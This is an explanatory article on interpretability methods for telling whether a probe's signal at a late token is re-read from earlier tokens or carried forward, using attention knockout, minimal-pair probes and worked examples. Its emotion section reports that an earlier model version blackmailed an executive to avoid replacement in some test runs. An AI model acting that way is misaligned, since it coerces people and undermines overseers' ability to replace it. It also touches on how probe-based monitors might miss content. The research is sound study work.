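# Testing whether a probe's signal is re-read from earlier tokens or carried forward: attention knockout, activation patching and cache interventions

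## How information travels between tokens in a transformer

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Probes can recover the tense of a sentence, the location of an object in a story or the mood of a speaker, often far from the words that convey them. If a story mentions early on that Carla filled a cup with tea, a probe applied several hundred words later may still recover "tea" from the activations there.

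Two processes can produce this result. The model may reread the content from the words that state it, or it may have already processed those words and be carrying the outcome forward in later positions or layers. Researchers try to tell these apart by intervening on the model while it runs. They block the connection between the late token and the early ones, swap activations between two runs, or remove and replace the stored vectors through which tokens pass content to one another. How to interpret these experiments depends on which routes the architecture allows.

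### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here, the source tokens are the early tokens that state or imply the content in question, and the reading position is the later token where researchers apply the probe or where the model produces its answer.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-like models. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, the embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector it received. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. There is one stream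 per token position. If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_i^{\text{mid}} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{\ell}(h_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

The feed-forward block (FFN) at position $i$ takes only that position's vector as input. The attention block also takes input from other positions, which in a decoder-only model are always earlier ones. Information therefore moves between tokens inside the network only through attention. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the resulting vector into scores for every possible next token.

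The blocks add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds therefore persists until another layer actively deletes it. They also report hints that some attention heads and neurons delete information this way, so persistence is the default but is not guaranteed.

A linear probe on this architecture is simply a weighted sum of the numbers in one residual-stream vector:

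$$\text{score} = w \cdot h_t^{\ell} + b.$$

Researchers choose a position $t$ and a layer $\ell$, collect activations there for many labelled texts, and fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score predicts the label. The vector $w$ is the direction the probe reads. A good fit shows that the content can be recovered from the activations at that position and layer, but not that the model uses it.

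### Attention, keys and values

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The head then compares the query at the current position $t$ with the keys of all positions up to $t$, and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$a_{t,j}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad o_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_{t,j}\,v_j .$$

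Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The expression on the left is the softmax function, which turns any match scores into positive weights that add up to one. If one position scores 0.405, another scores 0 and the rest score far lower, the first two weights are about 0.6 and 0.4, because $e^{0.405}$ is roughly 1.5. Another matrix converts $o_t$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds the result at position $t$.

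Queries and keys determine which tokens an attention head reads from, and values determine what information it takes from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable.

An attention block's output can also be separated by source position. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, write it as a sum with one term for each pair of head and earlier position, and treat each term as a separate channel into the residual stream. This decomposition holds the attention weights fixed at their values from a given forward pass. But each weight depends on all the keys through the softmax denominator, so removing one channel can change the others.

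When a model generates text, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, because no token's activations depend on later tokens. Inference software therefore stores them in a key-value cache (KV cache), which holds one key and one value per token for each head that produces them, in every attention layer. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Hidden States Drift*, contrast this cache with the residual stream at a single position. The residual stream there compresses the context according to the current query, so a token that receives almost no attention weight leaves almost no trace in it, while the cache keeps a separate entry for every token. In their schematic example, a token has a weight of 0.01 at one step and 0.65 at a later one. Content can therefore be absent from a position's own vector and still be available to the next position.

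The cached keys and values at each layer come from the residual stream one layer below, so attention in layer 20 can use only what earlier positions had computed by the end of layer 19. The blog post *information flow in transformers* attributes this limit to parallel training: the model can process all tokens of a training text at once, one layer at a time, as long as no token needs another token's final output. Attention in an early layer therefore retrieves lightly processed information with many layers left to work on it, while attention in a late layer retrieves more processed information with few layers left.

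This restriction has some consequences for tracing content:

- A relay position, meaning a token between source and reading position whose activations have picked up content from the source, must have done so in a lower layer than the one in which the reading position fetches from it. A model with a single attention layer cannot relay anything, and a chain of two relays needs at least three attention layers.
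- A later token may have to repeat work. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, a head sometimes has to compute for itself what earlier residual streams also compute, because they arrive at it only in higher layers. A conclusion that appears at an earlier token in layer 40 is of no use to layer 20 of a later one.
- The output of the last layer at a past position is a dead end as far as attention is concerned. No layer sits above it to turn it into keys and values. A probe may decode something there that no later token can obtain from that vector.

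### Why "carried forward" does not mean one persistent state

The phrase suggests a memory that moves along with the text, and some networks do have one. A recurrent network keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, study such models in the Mamba family, and write the update schematically as

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t S_t + D_t u_t,$$

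where $u_t$ is the input at token $t$ and $y_t$ the output. Whatever the block retains from the whole preceding text has to fit into $S_t$. The residual stream in these models is local to a token, while the state compresses everything before it, and Wang and Reid find that the two give different readings. In Mamba-2, a readout from the recurrent state recovered known intermediate concepts better than the same kind of readout from the residual stream on all six of their task families.

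A standard transformer has nothing that corresponds to $S_t$. The residual stream at token 500 starts from that token's embedding and receives everything else through attention, rather than continuing the stream at token 499. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) describes transformers in recurrent terms, but the state is then a matrix of cached tokens that gains a row with every token, without any upper bound. Content is carried forward in such a model if it reaches the probe from the row of a token after the source, or from a lower layer at the reading position itself, without being read again from the source.

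Many recent models are not standard in this sense. *PrefixChain* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K3 among the hybrids that interleave recurrent layers with ordinary attention, and Qwen3.8-27B has three recurrent blocks for every attention block. In the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026), 24 layers are recurrent and only 8 use softmax attention. The KV cache of such a model grows with the text, while the recurrent state stays the same size. The recurrent layers also carry information between positions, and an experiment that blocks only softmax attention does not block this transfer. The discussion below concerns standard decoder-only transformers unless it names a hybrid.

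### Four ways in which content can reach the probe

The most direct possibility is re-reading, in which an attention head at the reading position attends to the source tokens and retrieves the content from them. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, find this pattern in a task about objects in seven boxes. The text lists each box's contents, describes some changes ("Put the watch into Box 1") and ends with "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, attention heads at the last token attend to the object's earlier token and raise the object's score as the next token.

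Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model keeps a running record of all the boxes. They trained probes on that last token to predict which box each object was in. For objects the text had mentioned, accuracy stayed below 30%, against about 12% for chance. Probes for whether an object was in the box under question were close to 90% accurate, with chance at about 50%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant content once the question is clear. A linear probe can miss a record stored in another format, but the evidence from the attention heads supports the same conclusion.

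The reading position can also fetch content from a relay, a token that did not state the content but had absorbed it earlier. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave models long rows of identical items to count. No single token states the total, so the model cannot re-read it directly from any one of them. They then replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve items with those from a row of different length, without changing the text. When the row continued, the model counted on from the transplanted total in 10 of 13 test cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. The last few items evidently carry the count to some extent, but in two of the three models the exact transfer failed more often than it succeeded, so other routes may well contribute.

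Sometimes the content is already in the reading position's residual stream from a lower layer, so no further fetch is needed. Suppose that attention in layer 30 brings in the word "tea". A probe at layer 45 of the same position can decode "tea" even if no head between these layers attends to the story. In that case the content arrived by layer 30, but it may have come from either the source or a relay. The answer to "is the model re-reading?" can therefore depend on the layer of the probe.

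The last way information can travel between tokens is through the text the model writes. A model that reasons step by step may write "Carla's cup now has tea in it", and later tokens can then attend to that sentence. The information leaves the network as ordinary tokens and returns as new embeddings, so anyone can read it in the transcript. Dai and Fan call such a chain of thought external memory and show that it can override a relay. When they transplanted states in an object-tracking task and let gemma-4-26b reason in writing, the model went back over the written history and undid the transplant in 38 of 39 cases. Writing helps only where the text contains a landmark that a note can refer to. With reasoning switched on, the length of history that models could track rose in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. For identical items, which provide no such landmark, the median counting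 capacity did not change across 77 pairs.

Under the earlier definition, relayed content and content already in the stream both count as carried forward. Content the model has written out counts as re-read, with the model's own sentence as the source.

### Pointers and payloads

A token can hold a pointer, which directs attention to another position, without holding the payload, which is the content stored there. Attention retrieves the payload only when it uses the pointer, much as a cloakroom attendant fetches a coat only when somebody presents the ticket.

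*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) describes how a transformer retrieves information from an earlier token. The model copies one piece of reference information, such as "first drink in the story", to two places. One copy, the address, sits at the earlier token alongside the payload, which is the information to be retrieved. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. The pointer goes into the later token's query and the address into the earlier token's key. Because the query and key match, attention copies the payload to the later token.

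The researchers observed both stages at the prompt's final token in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their example, the correct answer to a question about a story was "coffee". They replaced the activations at that token with those from a second story, whose answer was "tea". Beyond layer 56, this changed the output to "tea" in all 80 test cases, so the payload had arrived by then. Between layers 34 and 52, the output became "beer", the answer to neither story, because the inserted activations referred to the first drink mentioned and the model looked up the first drink in the original story.

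Tokens can relay either a pointer, which indicates where to find content, or a payload, which is the content itself. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a relayed pointer in a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, when the model lists the image panels that show a requested shape. At the comma between two answers, a probe identified the panel due next in 98% of cases at layer 18 and in all cases at layer 20. Attention heads at the comma then attended to the image accordingly. In the box task, Tang and colleagues find that information about an object's position passes from an earlier mention of the box number to the mention in the question, then to the last token, where other heads use it to find the object. The model carries the pointer forward and re-reads the payload within a single answer. Whether a probe's signal is re-read therefore depends on which of the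 two the probe decodes.

### What depends on the difference

A monitor might apply a probe to an assistant's latest tokens and raise an alarm if the user disclosed a dangerous plan earlier on. When a conversation outgrows the context, the system may drop the oldest entries from its cache. If the probe's signal depends on re-reading, the alarm stops once the disclosure is gone. If intermediate tokens hold the content and their own entries remain, the signal can outlast the text. The same distinction determines whether it is right to speak of a model's "state". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) find directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage and do not persistently track how any one character feels. They also trained a probe on dialogues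 in which a speaker's emotion often goes unexpressed, and it scored between 39% and 83%, where chance is about 7%. They did not call this a lasting emotional state, because the passages in ordinary documents that activated the probe most had little discernible emotional content. They suggest that such a state, if it exists, may have a nonlinear form, or may lie in the keys and values of the context, from which attention can recall it when needed. A probe may give the same reading for an assistant that looks up its earlier anger in the transcript as for one that has been angry throughout, even though the two are in different conditions.

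### A worked example

In a very small model that illustrates the problem, the source token $s$ holds a number $x$, either +1 or −1. A relay token $m$ has copied $x$ from $s$ in a lower layer, and a neutral token has the value 0. At the reading position $t$, two attention heads in the same layer produce the following outputs, and the probe score is their sum.

| Head | Weight on $s$ (value $x$) | Weight on $m$ (value $x$) | Weight on neutral token (value 0) | Output |
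|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | $0.6x$ |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | $0.4x$ |

$$\text{score} = (0.6x + 0.4\cdot 0) + (0.4x + 0.6\cdot 0) = x.$$

The score always equals the source's value, +1 or −1, so the probe is always right. By construction, 60% of its signal comes directly from the source and 40% through the relay.

The score doesn't show how much of the signal comes from the source $s$ and how much from the relay $m$. If head A put all its weight on $s$ and head B put all its weight on the neutral token, the score would be $x + 0 = x$. If head A put all its weight on the neutral token and head B put all its weight on $m$, the score would be $0 + x = x$. In general, if a share $p$ of the signal comes from the source and the rest from the relay, the score is $px + (1-p)x = x$ for any $p$ between 0 and 1. More data from ordinary runs would not help, because $m$ is a faithful copy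 and its value never differs from the value at $s$. The table of attention weights answers the question here only because the example specifies what $m$ contains. In a real model, the value at $m$ is an unlabeled vector, and attention to a comma could be carrying $x$ or nothing of interest.

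## What a probe reading at a later token shows by itself

In the small model above, the probe score was the same whether the signal came from the source, the relay or both, so accuracy at a late token does not show which route the signal took. A single accuracy figure is not enough to support even the weaker claim that some content is present or absent at that token.

### Controls for a successful probe

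A probe's accuracy should be compared with what a probe could achieve without the content, most simply by always guessing the most common answer. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, trained a probe at the end of maths questions to recover the last digit of the largest number in each question. The probe scored 40.8%, exactly the rate for always guessing the most common digit, even though this is well above the 10% expected from picking one of the ten digits at random.

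As a second check, researchers shuffle the labels and retrain the probe on the same activations. Accuracy on unseen examples should fall to the level of guessing. If it stays higher, the procedure is flawed. For example, the researchers may have tried many layers and chosen the one that scored best on the test examples.

A flexible probe can also succeed by memorizing. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, researchers give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "cup" might always belong to class 3 and "tea" to class 1. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing the words and memorizing their assignments. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on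 the control task, most of its success may come from memorization.

Merin ran into a similar issue with Qwen2.5-7B, on problems that require adding or subtracting two digits. One token before the model wrote the result, a probe could read the sum almost perfectly. It could also read four random functions of the two digits, with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. The activations apparently identify the pair of digits, and a probe can learn any function of that pair. The model did compute the result, since it wrote it next, but the probe's accuracy could not have shown this.

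Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures what activations add to a baseline. Researchers train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the activations, and count only the second probe's improvement over the first. If the question is whether a late token holds information beyond the words of the prompt, those words are the natural baseline.

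These controls all test what the activations contain, so in the small model they would give the same results whatever share of the signal came from the source.

### Content that a standard probe misses

Merin tested whether a failed probe shows that the content is missing, using very simple content, a digit in a maths word problem, in four models. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B are standard transformers, while Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B are looped, which means they run the same layers up to four times.

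A standard probe trains on many different questions and has to work on kinds of question it has not seen. In Ouro-1.4B, such a probe read the digit perfectly at the digit's own token. One token later, it succeeded about half the time, and only early in the first loop. Three or more tokens later, it did no better than chance. From these results alone, one might conclude that the digit stays at its own token and that any later use requires re-reading it.

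Merin then used minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. Merin used 77 questions to build 137 families of ten prompts. The prompts in a family were identical except for the last digit of one number, which ran from 0 to 9. Any difference between their activations at a later token must therefore come from that digit.

The next step was to subtract each family's average. Roughly, the activation at the last token for question $q$ with digit $d$ is a large part that depends on the question plus a small part that depends on the digit:

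$$h_{q,d}\approx c_q+s_d,\qquad h_{q,d}-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{d'=0}^{9}h_{q,d'}\approx s_d-\bar s .$$

The subtraction removes $c_q$, which is the same for all ten prompts, and leaves only what the digit contributes. Merin trained the same kind of probe on these differences and tested it on unseen questions. The table gives accuracies at the last prompt token, with ranges across layers or loops. Chance is 0.10.

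| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe with more training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 (5,249 questions) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.72–0.92, mean 0.79 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 (45,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75–0.98, mean 0.88 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58–0.99, mean 0.85 | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 (45,249 questions) |

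The digit is clearly present at the last token, but the standard probe misses it most of the time. More training data helps but does not close the gap at these sizes. The 0.52 for Qwen2.5-7B comes from its last layer, and no other layer exceeded 0.29.

The digit is hard to read because it changes the activations so little. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten prompts of a family was 5% to 7% of the spread between questions. Merin also replaced the digit with random words in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The words changed the last token's activations more, along directions in which activations varied about as much, and the standard probe then scored between 0.24 and 0.74.

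The minimal-pair probe has an advantage because it needs all ten versions of a question. It tests only whether the digit is present and cannot decode it from a new prompt. Still, it does not depend entirely on the full set. When Merin subtracted one other version of the question instead of the average, accuracy was still between 0.65 and 0.90 across the four models.

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that content is absent, though the evidence is stronger when the surrounding text varies little. In bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where only the numbers change, the standard probe read both numbers at the last token with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00.

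### Readable content that may only be a copy

A probe's success is also ambiguous, because a probe that appears to read a computed value may be reading copies of the inputs that determine it. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about benches in a nearby park to the questions and varied either the number of benches or their colour. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe recovered the number with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 and the colour with 0.99 to 1.00. Varying the number changed the start of the model's answer in at most 2.6% of families. Every token Merin varied left a trace at the last position, whether or not the question needed it.

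To measure how accurate a probe can be with only copies of the digits, Merin trained the same probe on the digits themselves, each given as a one-hot code (a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the digit). Merin calls the resulting accuracy the copy ceiling. This is an instance of conditional probing, with the inputs as the baseline. Only accuracy above the ceiling suggests that the activations contain more than separate copies of the digits.

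The ceiling exists because a linear probe can only add up what it gets from each copy. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and the probe has to tell whether their sum is odd. From separate copies it can form a score $f(a)+g(b)$, which should be above some threshold $\theta$ for odd sums and below it for even ones. This requires

$$f(0)+g(1)>\theta,\quad f(1)+g(0)>\theta,\quad f(0)+g(0)<\theta,\quad f(1)+g(1)<\theta .$$

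The first two scores add up to more than $2\theta$, and the last two to less than $2\theta$. But both pairs have the same total, $f(0)+f(1)+g(0)+g(1)$, so no choice of $f$ and $g$ gets all four cases right. The probe can get at most three right, which is still more than half, so the appropriate comparison is the copy ceiling rather than chance.

Merin applied this test to word problems with the answer $a+b-c$, in which Ouro-1.4B never writes the intermediate sum $a+b$. Just before the last digit of the answer, the probe's accuracy on that sum was about 0.21 above the copy ceiling in one study and 0.22 above it in another. At the last prompt token, its accuracy did not exceed the ceiling.

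Accuracy above the ceiling shows that the model has combined the inputs, but not that it has computed the particular value the probe was trained on. In bare addition problems, the probe for the sum scored 0.37 above its ceiling at the last prompt token, and the probe for the difference $a-b$, which the problem does not require, scored 0.46 above its ceiling. The model had mixed the two numbers in some general way that made many combinations of them readable.

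Changing the operation helps to separate these cases. Merin wrote two versions of the sticker problems, one where a character receives $b$ more stickers and one where somebody takes $b$ away. In the addition version, the probe's accuracy was 0.21 above the ceiling for the sum and 0.08 above it for the difference. In the subtraction version, it was 0.08 above for the sum and 0.27 above for the difference. The probe
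did better, relative to the ceiling, on the value that the problem required. Comparing accuracies fails wherever any function of the two digits is readable, as in the Qwen2.5-7B example, so Merin repeated the comparison using the share of variance that each value explains. The pattern held, but the effect was tiny. In the addition version, the sum explained 0.6% of the variance left after removing the copies and the answer, and the difference 0.4%.

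This still does not establish that the model computed $a+b$ as a step toward the answer. The answer is $a+b-c$, so a model that had the answer and a copy of $c$ could produce the same probe reading. A value that a probe can read also may not affect the answer. In another arithmetic task, a standard probe at the last prompt token read a sub-answer with an accuracy of up to 0.58, compared with 0.20 for always guessing the most common value, yet replacing the whole state at that token left the answer unchanged.

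### Do the box probes rule out a running record?

Tang and colleagues trained probes on the seven-box task, and their conclusion rests partly on the failure of the whole-record probes. Those probes, which predicted the box of every object, stayed below 30%, while the probes for the box being asked about came close to 90%.

Each set had 100 probes, one for each object in the dataset, and the whole-record probes could also predict that an object was in no box. Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given text, so a probe could score well by always predicting absence. Tang and colleagues therefore also scored the probes on mentioned objects alone, and the figure of under 30% comes from this second scoring.

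Three details make this failure more informative than the standard probe's failure on digits. A third set of probes, which predicted only whether the text had mentioned an object, was highly accurate at the same token, so the token holds information about objects elsewhere in the text. The texts also follow a fixed pattern, which makes them more like bare additions than varied word problems. Finally, Tang and colleagues tried other tokens, including the full stop after the last change, which comes before the question, but none gave better results than the last token.

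Even the modest success of the whole-record probes may not come from a partial record. Suppose the objects are spread evenly over the seven boxes, and a probe correctly places only those in the box under question, then guesses among eight options for the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{7}+\frac{6}{7}\cdot\frac{1}{8}=0.25 .$$

That is close to what the probes achieved.

However, this evidence does not establish that the model has no running record. Recognizing that a text mentions an apple is easier than recovering which box the apple is in, so the other probes could have missed a record even though the mention probes succeeded. The model may store locations in a form that a separate linear probe for each object cannot read, for example by the order in which objects appear. The record could also be spread over many tokens, although Tang and colleagues report that probes on the phrases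 describing the changes did not recover the updated contents either.

A more sensitive test would use minimal pairs. Researchers could change the location of one object in a box that the question does not ask about, keep the rest of the text identical and compare the activations at the last token. A difference would show that some information about the other boxes reaches that token. That information might only be a copy of the changed box number, so the experiment would also need a copy ceiling. For now, the results are strong evidence against a complete record that a linear probe can read object by object from one token's activations, but weaker evidence against a running record in any form.

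The probe's high accuracy for the box under question may come from reading the answer the model is preparing, since at "Box 1 contains the" the model is about to name an object in Box 1. A linear probe can't detect whether the object's location matches the question's box number if the two are only stored separately, so the model must have combined them after the question named the box. But it could have retrieved the object from its original mention or from a later token that had already recorded the contents of Box 1.

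Tang and colleagues also asked whether the model works through the changes one layer at a time. If it did, the earlier contents of the box should be easiest to read in lower layers and the final contents in higher ones. They found no consistent pattern of this kind. This fits their view that the model gathers the relevant pieces in parallel, although this evidence again depends on linear probes being able to detect the intermediate steps.

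### The search for a lasting emotional state

The emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues raises the same problem for content that people would expect to last. To find a direction for each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve short stories on each of 100 topics about characters who feel it, with instructions not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, then over all stories for an emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral conversations.

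The resulting emotion vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and feeling great. In late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, and the difference peaked just before the assistant's reply.

In another test, a user says a marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Early layers showed little difference between the two versions during the party description. In late layers, the "happy" vector stayed more active in the "good" version, and the gap was very large just before the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as late layers carrying the emotional context forward.

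These comparisons are also minimal pairs, since one word or digit differs and the later text is the same. They show that the earlier word or digit affects the later activations, but not that the effect is carried forward in the sense used here. A later token could get the emotional context directly from "hard" or "good", or from any token in between.

The vectors' activity also depends on whom the text is currently about. In 16 scenarios, two people have different emotions and the text later refers to each of them again. When it refers to one person, the vector for that person's emotion becomes more active in later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stays low. The model seems to retrieve each emotion when it is needed, but the probe readings do not show which token it retrieves the emotion from.

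In dialogues, the researchers found separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The previous speaker's emotion can therefore be readable during the reply. The same directions apply to either role, and dialogues between other characters gave very similar directions, so these are not a dedicated record of the assistant's emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a lasting state with a probe that had to distinguish 15 emotions in five kinds of text. They trained it on activations from the turns of the speaker whose emotion they had specified. On held-out examples, where chance is 6.7%, it scored as follows.

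| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it and displays another | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses somebody else's emotion | 82.6% |

The same probe did not generalize to ordinary documents, where its activations were very low. The researchers suspect that it had learned peculiarities of its training data.

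The training data suggests two ways the probe could succeed. In all five conditions, an introduction states which emotion the speaker feels, as the instructions for generating the texts required. The probe could therefore be detecting a trace of the emotion word at later tokens, much as Merin's minimal-pair probe detected the colour of the benches. The speaker's wording may also contain clues, because in every condition except the neutral topic, a model wrote the speaker's words from instructions that specified the emotion. The neutral dialogues already existed, and the researchers added only an introduction. Accuracy was much lower on these dialogues, as expected if such clues helped in the other conditions. It was still well above chance, so something from the introduction did reach the later tokens, but the result doesn't show whether it was a copied word or a representation of how the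 speaker feels.

A probe can pick up something other than its label. In a related experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues computed vectors from dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and displays another, hoping to capture the hidden feeling. The vector for hidden anger instead responded to phrases such as "I am not angry". When they added these vectors to the model's activations, characters tended to deny the emotion. The researchers concluded that the vectors represent the deflection of an emotion, not an inner state behind the words.

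Sofroniew and colleagues suggested that a lasting state might have a nonlinear form or lie in the cached keys and values. The failure on ordinary documents is compatible with both ideas but isn't specific evidence for either.

They intervene by steering, which means adding an emotion vector to the residual stream and observing what the model does. In 22% of runs of one test scenario, an earlier version of the model blackmailed an executive to prevent its own replacement. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering away from it reduced it to zero. The vectors can therefore influence behaviour, but because the experimenters add the vector themselves, steering doesn't show how it gets there in an ordinary run. They report no experiment that blocks attention to earlier emotional passages, swaps activations between conversations or replaces cached keys and values, so the suggestion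 about the cache remains untested.

### Probes that pool over many positions

The probes discussed so far each read one token at a time. Other probes combine the activations of many tokens, which can make them much more accurate but removes the information about where the content is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early a model's final answer becomes available while it reasons in writing. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B four-option multiple-choice questions and trained probes to predict the model's eventual choice from an unfinished chain of thought.

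Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance across layers and positions. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, succeeded. In schematic form, such a probe computes

$$\text{score}_c=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_j\,(w_c\cdot h_j),\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(u\cdot h_j)}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(u\cdot h_i)},$$

where $c$ is one of the four options, $w_c$ is the direction for that option and $u$ is a learned vector that determines the weights. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on prefixes of random length so that they would work at any point in the reasoning.

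This design suits the paper's question because it makes no difference there which tokens contain the answer. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident at the start of the reasoning and stayed so throughout. The answer was evidently available early, even though the model kept writing as if the question were still open.

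It makes all the difference for tracing where content is stored. An attention probe does its own re-reading: it looks back over the tokens and retrieves the content itself, whether or not the model ever does so. Suppose that only the first of three tokens contains $x$ and the other two contain nothing relevant. A probe that puts all its weight on the first token has the score

$$1\cdot x+0\cdot 0+0\cdot 0=x .$$

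If all three tokens contain $x$, any attention weights that add up to one also give $x$. The attention probe therefore gives the same result in both cases, but a linear probe at the third token would distinguish them, provided it can read $x$ there.

Boppana and colleagues attribute the linear probes' failure to the model updating its answer at specific tokens, which makes an arbitrary token unlikely to encode the answer consistently. That is plausible, but Merin's results suggest that chains of thought vary a great deal and that many tokens might contain a trace of the answer too faint for a standard probe to detect. The difference between the two kinds of probe does not settle which explanation is right.

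The weights of an attention probe show which tokens the probe uses, which may differ from the tokens the model uses. If several tokens contain the same content, the probe can rely on any of them. A pooled probe that monitors a whole conversation for a dangerous plan may flag it because of the original disclosure alone, even if no information about the plan has reached the assistant's latest tokens. Restricting the pool to tokens after the disclosure removes this ambiguity. If the probe still succeeds, at least one later token contains relevant information, though that information could have come directly from the disclosure or through a relay.

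## Blocking attention to the source tokens

Attention is the only route between tokens in a standard transformer, so researchers can block chosen attention connections, run the model again and see whether the probe's reading changes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called attention knockout, to study how models recall facts.

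### The procedure

Researchers first choose a set $T$ of query positions, a set $S$ of key positions that those may not attend to, and a set $L$ of layers in which the ban applies. They then add a mask term $M$ to the attention scores:

$$a_{t,j}^{\ell}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}+M_{t,j}^{\ell}\right)}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}+M_{t,i}^{\ell}\right)},\qquad M_{t,j}^{\ell}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } t\in T,\ j\in S,\ \ell\in L\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

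Because $e^{-\infty}=0$, a blocked connection has a weight of exactly zero. The remaining weights still add up to one, so the attention that the blocked tokens would have received goes to other tokens. The mask usually applies to every head in the chosen layers. Transformers already use the same kind of mask to stop tokens from attending to later ones, so blocking is easy to implement.

Researchers run the same text with and without the mask. If they measure the model's answer, they usually report the relative change in its probability, $(p_{\text{blocked}}-p)/p$. If they measure a probe's output, they keep the weights $w$ and $b$ from the normal runs and apply them to the new activations. This tests whether the original signal survives. Retraining the probe on the blocked runs would instead test whether any trace of the content is still readable.

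The result also depends on which layers are blocked. A block above the probe's layer cannot affect the probe. In the earlier example, "tea" arrives in layer 30 and the probe reads layer 45. Blocking attention to the story in layers 31 to 45 leaves the reading intact, but also blocking it in layer 30 removes the reading. Researchers can vary the layer where the block starts to find the layer by which the content has arrived.

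### Three scopes in the small model

In the two-head model, a source token $s$ holds $x$ and a relay token $m$ holds a copy of it. At $t$, head A reads $s$ and head B reads $m$, so the probe's score is $0.6x+0.4x$. If the mask stops $t$ from attending to $s$, head A puts all its weight on the neutral token and outputs 0. Head B still reads the copy at $m$, so the score is $0.4x$. If the mask stops $t$ from attending to $m$ instead, head B outputs 0 and the score is $0.6x$.

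A wider block stops both $m$ and $t$ from attending to $s$. The relay then never receives $x$. Assuming it has nothing else to copy, it holds 0, so both heads and the probe output 0. The table compares the example with two extreme cases, in which the whole signal takes one route.

| Blocked connections | Example | Re-reading only | Relay only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| $t$ from $s$ | $0.4x$ | 0 | $x$ |
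| $t$ from $m$ | $0.6x$ | $x$ | 0 |
| $m$ and $t$ from $s$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

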